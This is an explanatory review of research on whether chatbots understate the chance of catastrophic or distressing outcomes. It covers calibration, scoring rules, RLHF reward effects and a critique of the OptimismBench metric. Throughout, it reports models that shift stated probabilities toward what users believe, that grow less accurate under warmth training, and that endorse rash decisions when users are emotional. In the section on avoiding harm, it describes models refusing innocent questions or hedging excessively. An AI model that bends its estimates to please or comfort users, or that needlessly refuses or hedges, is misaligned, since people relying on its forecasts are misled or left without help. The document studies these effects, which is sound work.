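# Do language models soften their forecasts of catastrophic or distressing outcomes?

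## What a softened forecast would look like

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event. People ask them how likely a recession, war or pandemic is, and researchers compare their forecasts with those of human crowds and experts. The companies that build these models also train them to be helpful and pleasant, which could plausibly lead them to understate the chance of bad outcomes. Softening means giving a bad outcome a lower probability than the evidence warrants because the outcome is bad. A model can also underestimate the chance of war for other reasons, such as lacking the latest news or giving low probabilities to everything.

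Language models do sometimes err in a particular direction, but few tests isolate softening, and several find the opposite. Some results look like softening. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, found that three of five models badly under-predicted personal attacks in online arguments, though two Llama models over-predicted them on Reddit. By contrast, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models set the upper end of their epidemic forecasts too high because they extend a growth curve past the point where it breaks. Other errors have little to do with whether the outcome is good or bad. When Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models about escalation in conflict zones, Llama-3.3-70B predicted it in all 210 cases from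 the countries that English-language media cover least, and GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from the countries those media cover most.

Testing whether assistant training causes softening requires comparing models before and after that training. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Assistant training, which often uses human ratings of replies, turns it into a chat assistant. If raters reward reassurance, for example, the assistant should soften its forecasts more than the base model does. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared 11 pairs of base and assistant models on a measure of optimism. Scores rose after assistant training in the Llama family and fell in the Qwen family, so assistant training does not consistently make models more optimistic.

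### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event happening by some date. One question in ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, is whether US health authorities will report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu by the end of the year (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). A model that is sure they will should answer 1.0, as *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) explains, and a model that is sure they won't should answer 0. A model that is unsure but has some evidence leaning one way might answer 0.3.

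A single outcome almost never proves such a forecast wrong. If a model gave an outbreak a 3% chance and the outbreak happened, 3% may still have been the right number. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) say the main complication of all yes-or-no forecasting is that nobody observes the true probability, only what happened. Every measure below therefore needs many forecasts.

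**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) applied this check to forecasts of football matches. Averaged over seven model versions, the forecasts were fairly close to the observed frequencies, and the errors had no consistent direction. Football is a useful comparison because a forecast of a draw distresses hardly anyone. If a model were well calibrated on football but gave wars too low a probability, there would be some reason to suspect softening.

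Calibration also depends on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models were overconfident. Qwen-32B, for example, assigned probabilities near 100% to events that happened half the time. But when the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models assigned about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A researcher who tested only the narrative prompt, and only on disasters, could have mistaken this underconfidence for softening.

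**Signed error** is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Suppose a model gives each of ten countries a 10% chance of a coup, and two of them have one. The signed error is 10 minus 20, or −10 points. A negative figure on bad events means the forecaster underestimated how often they would happen. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 questions on mixed subjects. The average forecast was 57%, and 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, so the signed error was about +12 points.

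The **Brier score** measures overall accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

A **crowd baseline** is the combined forecast of many people, taken from a forecasting platform or a prediction market. Schoenegger and colleagues used the median forecast from a tournament with 925 human participants. The crowd scored 0.19 and the combined models 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crowd baselines are most useful when outcomes are still years away, but they can only show that a model and a crowd disagree. If a crowd puts the chance of a war at 10% and a model puts it at 6%, the crowd's forecast may be the less accurate one.

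### Four errors that resemble one another

Softening can be confused with three other biases. Hedging means pulling every probability toward 50%, whether or not the outcome is distressing. No-change bias means giving too little probability to any change, good or bad. Yes-bias, or acquiescence, means giving too much probability to whatever outcome the question names.

Three invented examples show how the errors differ. Suppose a new war between two quiet neighbours has a true probability of 3%, and the fall of a government that has just lost its majority has a true probability of 80%. Both events would be bad, and both would be changes from the status quo. Suppose also that a war already under way has a 30% chance of ending this year, which would be good. The table gives a simple rule for each error, mostly in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance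 that it does not. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and halving those odds to 2 to 1 gives a probability of 67%.

| Error | Rule in this example | New war (true 3%) | Government falls (true 80%) | Current war ends (true 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | Halve the odds of the bad outcome | 1.5% | 67% | 46% |
| Hedging | Move halfway to 50% | 26.5% | 65% | 40% |
| No-change bias | Halve the odds of any change | 1.5% | 67% | 18% |
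| Yes-bias | Double the odds of whatever the question names | 6% | 89% | 46% |

For the falling government, softening gives a forecast of 67% and hedging gives 65%, a difference no realistic test could detect. For the new war, softening gives 1.5% and hedging gives 26.5%, with the true probability between them. Researchers can therefore distinguish softening from hedging using rare bad events but not likely ones. This is a problem because rare events are also the hardest to score.

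Hedging is another possible explanation. Alur and colleagues report that models often give a forecast of 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, and that they stop at 0.95 even when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They suspect that this comes from training on human ratings, which is also the suspected cause of softening. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. On events that went on to happen, models mostly gave lower probabilities than the betting market did, even with market data in the prompt. But because that result covers only events that happened, it can't distinguish hedging from softening or from a tendency to give low probabilities for everything, since all three would put forecasts below the market.

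The usual remedy for hedging is to push forecasts away from 50% by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Alur and colleagues used about 1.73, and their Brier score improved from 0.114 to 0.108. When Yuan and colleagues tried this kind of correction on forecasts from GPT-5.1, the score got slightly worse. This may be because Alur and colleagues' system averaged ten forecasts per question, and averaging itself moves forecasts toward 50%. Correcting a softened forecast as if it were hedged would make it less accurate. If an event's true probability is 3% and the softened forecast is 1.5%, the same multiplier lowers the forecast to 0.07%.

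No-change bias is harder to rule out because it produces the same forecasts as softening on the two bad events. Questions about good changes can distinguish the two. A model that softens puts the end of the current war at 46%, which is too high, because continued war is the bad outcome, while a model with no-change bias puts it at 18%, which is too low, because peace would also be a change. A test set made up entirely of bad news, such as new wars, outbreaks, coups and crashes, can't distinguish them, however many questions it has.

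Yes-bias raises a model's forecast of a named disaster, so it can hide softening. If a model had both habits at the strengths in the table, they would cancel out on the bad events, and its forecasts would match the true 3% and 80%. The error would show only on the question about peace, where the model would forecast 63% against a true 30%. The standard check for yes-bias is to ask each question both ways. The chance that a ceasefire holds and the chance that it fails must add up to 100%, but a model with yes-bias gives two forecasts that add up to more.

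The habit can also favour "no". Schoenegger and colleagues read their average of 57% as a possible yes-bias, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned toward "no" on yes/no questions in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. A lean toward "no" would lower the forecast for any named disaster, which would look like softening. It would also have the same effect as no-change bias on all three questions in the table. Asking whether the current war will continue would separate those two. If the true probability is 70%, no-change bias would raise the answer to 82%, while a "no" habit of the same strength would lower it to 54%.

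Newer models still make such contradictory forecasts. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 could search the web and was told to be well calibrated. Even so, on a typical question, the probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening added up to about 20 points more or less than 100%.

A reply can also comfort someone without giving a wrong number. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models explain probabilities less often when the scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. This omission is worrying, and a test that scores stated probabilities will miss it.

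### Why overall accuracy can hide a lean

Most published comparisons of AI forecasters rank them by Brier score, and a good Brier score is weak evidence against softening. A little algebra shows why. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. The event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a score of q². The expected score is

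p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If a calibrated forecaster lowers every forecast by d, so that q = p − d, the penalty is d² whatever p was, as long as no forecast drops below zero. Lowering every forecast by 5 percentage points therefore adds a penalty of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

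Softening every forecast by 5 points would worsen a forecaster's score by 0.0025, which is tiny by the standards of the field. In the ForecastBench results that Bastani and colleagues published in October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 (lower is better). That gap of 0.02 is eight times the effect of the 5-point shift. Softening alone would worsen a score that much only if a forecaster took about 14 points off every answer. Bastani and colleagues also estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so two months of progress at that rate would more than offset a 5-point shift. If only one question in five concerns something bad, the shift would worsen the score by just 0.0005.

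A reduction of five percentage points may matter to the person who asked for the forecast. It turns a 6% risk into a 1% risk, and many people would prepare for the first but ignore the second. Halving the forecast for the new war in the table worsens the score by about 0.0002.

A Brier score can mislead about whether forecasts lean high or low. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees. With the plainest prompt, the model scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133 (lower is better). The model did much better than the market on events that did not happen (0.050 against 0.090), but much worse on those that did (0.341 against 0.259). Its forecasts averaged 25%, against the market's 33%, in a set where most events did not happen.

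Pratt and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias toward low probabilities and not of skill. The averages alone don't establish that, because their split scores imply that only about a quarter of the events happened, which makes an average forecast of 25% roughly right. The better evidence is that when they asked for the chance that each event would *not* happen, PaLM 2's answers averaged 60%. Consistent answers to the two versions would total 100%, but these averages total only 85%. If the events had been disasters, PaLM 2 would have looked about right on average under the original wording but alarmist under the reversed wording, since a 60% chance of safety implies a 40% chance of disaster.

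Signed error keeps the direction that squaring removes, so the 5-point shift appears in full, as −5 points. But signed error is also an average, so opposite errors cancel. The hedger in the table is 23.5 points too high on the new war and 15 points too low on the falling government, which averages to a signed error of about +4. A test for softening therefore has to separate rare bad events from likely ones, and bad events from good ones, before averaging the errors.

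## How assistant training could change a stated probability

Assistant training could soften forecasts without anyone intending it. People who rate a chatbot's replies can't check a forecast about next year, so they have to judge it partly by how it reads. They may prefer reassuring replies, but they may also prefer confident ones, cautious ones or ones that agree with them, and each preference would distort forecasts differently.

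### From ratings to a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a base model on example conversations, a step called instruction tuning. The model then writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Using many of these choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the quantity that this training minimises:

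−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

R is the score, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns the gap d between two scores into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the rejected one's. In the last step, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose two replies to a question about war differ only in the chance they state, 5% or 10%, and raters pick the 5% reply 55% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.2, since σ(0.2) is 0.55. Many versions of RLHF also penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight on that penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and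 a model that began by giving the two replies equally often would end up giving the 5% reply 88% of the time.

### Next-word probabilities and written percentages

Researchers can ask a model whether a ceasefire will hold and measure the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word, or they can ask for a percentage and read what it writes. The two numbers may not match, and training affects them differently. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model rewarded for each right answer gets the most reward by always saying "yes", so training pushes the next-word probability toward 100%. Training moves the written percentage toward whichever figure the reward model scores highly.

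Training on plain text, by contrast, favours good calibration of next-word probabilities. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training error just by lowering that figure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this kind of training rarely leaves such an easy gain unused. In their tests, base models were well calibrated on question answering when they replied without step-by-step reasoning, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration.

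OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of a model before and after assistant training. It plots the model's next-word probabilities for A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against how often answers with those probabilities were right. The two matched closely for the base model and much less well after assistant training.

Other early work disagreed about the cause and severity of the damage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single correction largely fixed it. With two options, the correction amounts to dividing the log-odds by 2.5. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributed most of the damage to instruction tuning and found that RLHF added little.

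Developers have since stopped publishing such curves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers can make the comparison only where a developer has also released the base model.

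*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their chat versions. It measured calibration error, the average gap in either direction between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. On MMLU questions, the error in next-word probabilities averaged 6 points for the base models and 22 points for the chat versions. The error in written percentages was 39 points for the base models and 61 points for the chat versions.

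The second pair of figures needs careful interpretation because the models rated all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong. A model that always answered 100% would have an error of 75 points, so the chat models were close to approving every option, which is a form of yes-bias.

The pattern in GPT-4's calibration curves may not carry over to forecasting. On questions about future events, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that the written percentages of a Llama 3.3 chat model had a Brier score of 0.157 (lower is better). A method that uses the probability of "true" as the next word scored 0.265, worse than answering 50% to every question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war sees only the written percentage, so GPT-4's curves, which use next-word probabilities, are weak evidence about the forecast that person gets.

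### What each kind of reward predicts

The table shows the errors that each proposed route would produce if it acted alone.

| What training rewards | Unlikely disaster | Likely disaster | Unlikely good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Agreement with the user | Closer to the user's belief | Closer to the user's belief | Closer to the user's belief |
| Comfort | Too low | Too low | Too high |
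| Avoiding harmful content | Too low, or no answer | Too low, or no answer | Little change |
| Not overclaiming | Too high | Too low | Too high |

Only training that rewards comfort or the avoidance of harmful content would be expected to soften forecasts, but rewarding confidence can have an effect that looks similar. If training multiplied a model's log-odds by 2.5, the reverse of the 2022 correction, it would lower a 10% risk of war to 0.4%. It would also lower a 10% chance of peace to 0.4% and raise a 90% risk of war to 99.6%.

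### Raters who dislike doubt

There is direct evidence that human raters penalise expressed uncertainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the preference data behind a public reward model for phrases such as "I'm not sure". These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases that stress certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected texts, so the raters disliked doubt but did not particularly favour certainty.

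The reward model was much more biased than that small gap suggests. When Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and unsure ones −1.86. They also found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used unsure wording more often than certain wording, while the RLHF versions did the opposite.

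Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in confidence scores. They attached a random score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to identical replies. The reward models consistently rated the version with the high score higher, whether human raters had chosen or rejected the reply. Chat models trained on human preferences also gave themselves mostly high scores on common-sense questions, while earlier versions gave a wider range. Developers can correct this by retraining the reward model to favour high confidence only on good replies. When Leng and colleagues did so, a Llama 3 model's calibration error on maths problems was 6.44 points lower than with standard RLHF.

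It is less clear what either result means for forecasts. A model can state with complete confidence that the chance of war is 40%. Raters who dislike "I'm not sure, but perhaps 10%" might be satisfied with "The chance is 10%", so training could change the wording without changing the forecast. Neither experiment gives reason to expect different effects on forecasts of good and bad events.

### Answers that suit the user

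Training on human ratings may also reward agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured it in 18 models using 349 factual claims. They varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim and had other models judge how much belief the reply expressed. A score of 20 means the belief expressed in the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds.

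Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. Suppose a model with a score of 28 tells a neutral user that a disaster has a 10% chance. By the same rule, it would say about 17% to a user who seemed 90% sure the disaster would happen and about 6% to one who seemed 90% sure it wouldn't. So sycophancy softens forecasts for optimists and exaggerates them for pessimists. A frightened user could get either error, depending on whether the model goes along with the fear or with the hope that it is unfounded.

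Some of this may be reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three versions of its prompts, some of which asked how a negotiation would end. One version gave no opinion, one said that an unnamed person expected a certain outcome, and one said that the user expected it. Models moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the unnamed person's, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models sided more often with a source described as reliable than with a user who contradicted it.

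An explicit request for reassurance seems to have a large effect. In an informal experiment, someone asked GPT-4o how likely researchers were to solve AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before 2040. Telling the model that it was trying to reassure its audience raised the answer by nearly 30%, whether the audience was researchers or policymakers. The experiment used one question and one model, with eight runs for each version of the prompt, and nobody knows the right answer. Asking again in the same conversation lowered the answer when the prompt asked for reassurance and raised it when it didn't.

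That prompt was an instruction, which worried users usually don't give. This probably matters, because all 18 models in Botas and colleagues' test deferred more when the user set them a task than when the user asked a question. Claude Fable 5's deference rose from +1 for questions to +19 for tasks.

Larger studies of emotional users have measured advice and factual accuracy, which are only indirect evidence about forecasts. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that emotional language raised six commercial models' endorsement of premature decisions by 12.9 points on average. The effect was significant in every model except Claude Opus, which treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution. A model that endorses a rash decision may be playing down the risks, but the experiment didn't collect estimates of the probability that things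 would go wrong.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closer to testing pleasantness itself. Extra training for warmth raised error rates in five models by an average of 7.43 percentage points on plain questions, and by 8.87 points when the user expressed happiness, sadness or anger. The study did not test fear. Rewarding agreement may do less damage than rewarding warmth. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for sycophancy, and its calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance, though the training was short.

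### Avoiding harm and avoiding overclaiming

Developers also train models not to produce harmful content. For GPT-4, OpenAI rewarded refusals of dangerous requests and, separately, rewarded answers to harmless ones. It added the second reward because RLHF can make a model refuse innocent questions or respond by "excessively hedging". Training that makes a model less likely to write about violence might also make it less likely to predict violence. This is mostly conjecture, and Sicilia and Alikhani's results on personal attacks give evidence both for and against it.

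Caution can just as easily raise a forecast of harm as soften it, because a needless warning is usually safer for the developer than false comfort. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that chatbots are too cautious about health. Its rating criteria include recommending unnecessary medical visits and dwelling on worst cases when the risk is low.

Penalties for overclaiming would make stated probabilities less extreme, which is the hedging that Alur and colleagues attributed to RLHF. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, for example, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100% for events that went on to happen, even when the prompt showed that a betting market put them close to 100%. But Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market on events priced at 50–60%, so hedging varies between models. Many training incentives also discourage hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note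 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

The evidence for each of these routes is too weak to predict which way a given chatbot will lean. Several could operate at once, with relative strengths that depend on each developer's raters and rules. That would fit the opposite effects Cho and Koshiyama found in the Llama and Qwen families.

### Training on what happened

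Developers can also reward accurate forecasts. They collect questions whose answers are now known, show the model only news from before the outcome, and score its forecast against what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model earns the highest expected reward by stating the true probability, even when another number would be more comforting. A later study included a question from December 2025 about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. If they didn't, a hopeful forecast of 30% would earn −0.09 and a forecast of 5% would earn −0.0025. The strict version of the 2025 reward scores a missing forecast as −1, the worst possible result, so a model can't improve its score by refusing to answer.

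In the later study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. The model, an open one from OpenAI, had already been through assistant training. It wrote eight forecasts for each training question, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. With the Brier reward, the model's Brier score on the test questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165, and its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. A logarithmic reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, improved the Brier score about as much and cut calibration error further, to 0.043.

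Training with the logarithmic score does more to discourage a model from rounding down a small risk of disaster than training with the Brier score does. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast 1.5 percentage points too low is the same at any true probability, but the expected logarithmic penalty is about 13 times as large when the true probability is 3% as when it is 50%. Turtel and colleagues also tried a proper scoring rule that puts most of its weight on errors near 50%, and calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.110 to 0.095.

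*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that rewarding accuracy alone left a forecaster poorly calibrated, and that adding a Brier score to the reward fixed much of this. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that was still overconfident after specialised forecasting training. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate whether each forecast was correct, and these estimates were much better calibrated than the confidence the model wrote down. Part of that advantage may come from the classifiers' own training, which used known outcomes. Even so, a model's stated probability can leave out information that the model contains.

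Training a model on how events turned out can also lower its forecasts in a way that looks like softening. After this training, Turtel and colleagues' models gave low probabilities much more often. Only about 28% of the events in their questions happened, so many of the lower forecasts were more accurate. If a chatbot gives a lower chance of a new war than its predecessor did, it may be softening the estimate to comfort the user, or it may have learned that most of the wars people ask about don't start.

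## OptimismBench and its paired questions

OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, comes closest to testing directly whether assistant training makes models hopeful. They asked each model for the chance that something succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails. Most models are optimistic by their scoring, but the score measures yes-bias, the tendency to favor whichever outcome the question names. It stays the same if success and failure swap places, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism.

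### How the test works

The benchmark has 60 short scenarios, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but still finds some topics less familiar. Each model received the scenario in two separate messages, one asking for the probability that the student passes and the other for the probability that the student does not pass. The model had to reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. Most models answered every question ten times.

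The two answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama score the mismatch with a quantity they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. Cho and Koshiyama call the model optimistic if its direct answer about success is higher than that, which makes Skew positive, and pessimistic if it is lower.

Cho and Koshiyama report results for 16 models from eight companies. Fourteen scored as optimistic, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. But the main results table in the appendix has 17 models, 15 of them with positive scores. A comparison across six languages adds Qwen3-32B, which scored slightly below zero in every language, from −0.3 in English to −3.3 in Korean and Russian. So their statement that pessimism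 appears only in Anthropic's frontier models isn't quite accurate. Scores varied much more between models than between languages.

Several checks suggest that Skew measures something stable. Fifteen control questions stated the probability outright or made it easy to work out, such as the chance of rolling more than 4 on a fair die. All models scored close to zero on these, so they can do the subtraction when the probability is given or easy to calculate. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes replies more random, changed the scores of four models by at most 0.8 points. Scores changed by less than 2 points when the scenario involved the model itself, or a close friend asking it for advice, instead of a stranger. Cho and Koshiyama take this as evidence against sycophancy.

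They also excluded every answer of exactly 50, counting it as a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 2% to 30% across models, and the filter presumably removed some honest estimates of 50%. Including the answers of 50 changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points.

### Why the score does not measure optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now play identical roles. Suppose a model gives a new restaurant a 30% chance of success and an 85% chance of failure. Both answers are pessimistic, but they total 115, so Skew is +15 and the model counts as optimistic. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The model counts as pessimistic because its answers total 85, making Skew −15, even though both answers are optimistic.

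You can't tell from skew alone which of a model's two answers is wrong. The original formula uses the answer about failure as a benchmark for the answer about success, but one could just as well do the opposite. Suppose a model answers 60% for success and 55% for failure, which gives a skew of +15. If the true chance of success is 45%, the answer about failure is right and the answer about success is too hopeful, but if the true chance is 60%, the answer about success is right and the one about failure is too gloomy.

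The same point in symbols shows what is missing. Let e(S) be the error in the answer about success and e(F) the error in the answer about failure, both in percentage points. The true probabilities add up to 100, so

Skew = e(S) + e(F)

An optimist overestimates success and underestimates failure, so e(S) is positive and e(F) is negative, and adding them cancels the optimism. Half the difference, (e(S) − e(F))/2, would be a better measure because it keeps the optimism and cancels any yes-bias that raises both answers equally. But calculating it requires the true probability, and the main attraction of Skew was that it didn't.

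The table applies the formula to some invented forecasters. The true chance of success is 60%.

| Forecaster | Success | Failure | Skew | OptimismBench label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 40% | 0 | Neutral |
| Hopeful on both questions | 75% | 25% | 0 | Neutral |
| Softens only when asked about failure | 60% | 25% | −15 | Pessimistic |
| Hedges halfway to 50% | 55% | 45% | 0 | Neutral |
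| Adds 10 points to whatever the question names | 70% | 50% | +20 | Optimistic |

OptimismBench would label a model pessimistic if it lowered its answer only when a question names the bad outcome, even though this is the most literal form of softening. A model that softened consistently, raising the chance of success as much as it lowered the chance of failure, would get a perfect score. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an extreme example of consistent error. A forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of probability.

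Skew can't detect hedging toward 50% either. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of weather and political events. They suggest that the models' inconsistencies resemble those of a person who recalls a few examples and combines them with a prior belief centred on 50%. If the underlying belief is θ, the average answer would be wθ + (1 − w)/2, where w is between 0 and 1 and falls as the prior gets stronger. The average answer for the opposite outcome would be w(1 − θ) + (1 − w)/2. The two add up to 1, so Skew is zero however strongly the forecaster hedges.

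Other researchers have used the same sum without treating it as optimism. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Its skew would be +20 whichever party's victory counted as success. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentages "likely" and "unlikely" stand for. The two percentages added up to 96 on average, compared with 85 in older studies of people. OptimismBench's rule would count the human total as pessimism, although it reflects only how people interpret two words. Petridis and colleagues note that the sum alone is not enough to tell which word in a pair is off, or in which direction.

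*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) explicitly interprets a positive sum as too much probability for "yes". Its questions were about how to classify short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, so neither answer was more hopeful than the other. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, those for a statement and its negation added up to about 5 points too much. When Li and colleagues took the probabilities from the model's next-word predictions instead, they added up to 26 points too little. By OptimismBench's measure, the same model would be optimistic under the first method and pessimistic under the second.

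Yes-bias also fits the spread of scores across companies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". One would expect such models to produce a mix of positive and negative Skews even if their answers didn't depend on whether an outcome was good.

### Checks that could not have caught the problem

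In one check, Cho and Koshiyama warned the models that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked them to correct for it. The pattern persisted, and they argue that this reflects something deep in the model. But the result would have been the same whether the models ignored the warning or followed it, because Skew depends on the sum of the two probabilities. If a model lowered its probability of success by 5 points and raised its probability of failure by 5, the sum and the Skew would not change.

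A ten-scenario pilot had a similar flaw. Seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action, such as approving a plan for bike lanes, and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven scored below zero, and Cho and Koshiyama describe them as cautious. The lowest score, −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, means that its two ratings added up to only about 30, so it seems to have been reluctant to recommend either option. A cautious model would rate the action low and the alternative high, and those ratings could easily add up to 100, which would give a score of zero.

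Cho and Koshiyama nearly acknowledge the objection when they discuss GPT-5.4-mini, which gave high answers to both questions. They attribute its score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism", which is a fair description of yes-bias, but they still count the model among the fourteen optimists. They also say that Skew measures internal consistency and that its size is meaningful only in comparison with other models, but that comparison has the same problem. None of the checks in their appendix separates yes-bias from optimism, although they cite *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, which found that merely putting a question in yes/no form changes models' answers.

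The questions about failure are often worded by just adding "not", as in "does not pass", so the bad outcome is also the negated one. If a model handles negation badly, its answers about failure will be worse even if it doesn't treat bad outcomes differently from good ones.

### What the separate averages show

The appendix also gives the average answers about success and failure separately for six models, from a pilot with five runs. These averages are more informative than their sum. The last column of the table below combines them into one estimate of success, the average of the success answer and 100 minus the failure answer. If yes-bias raises both answers equally, it cancels out of this estimate.

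| Model | Skew | Success | Failure | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 57.3% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.0 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +3.8 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4% | 48.9% | 47.3% |

The paper's discussion section has slightly different figures for GPT-5.4-mini, 56.7% and 56.4%, which add up to the same Skew.

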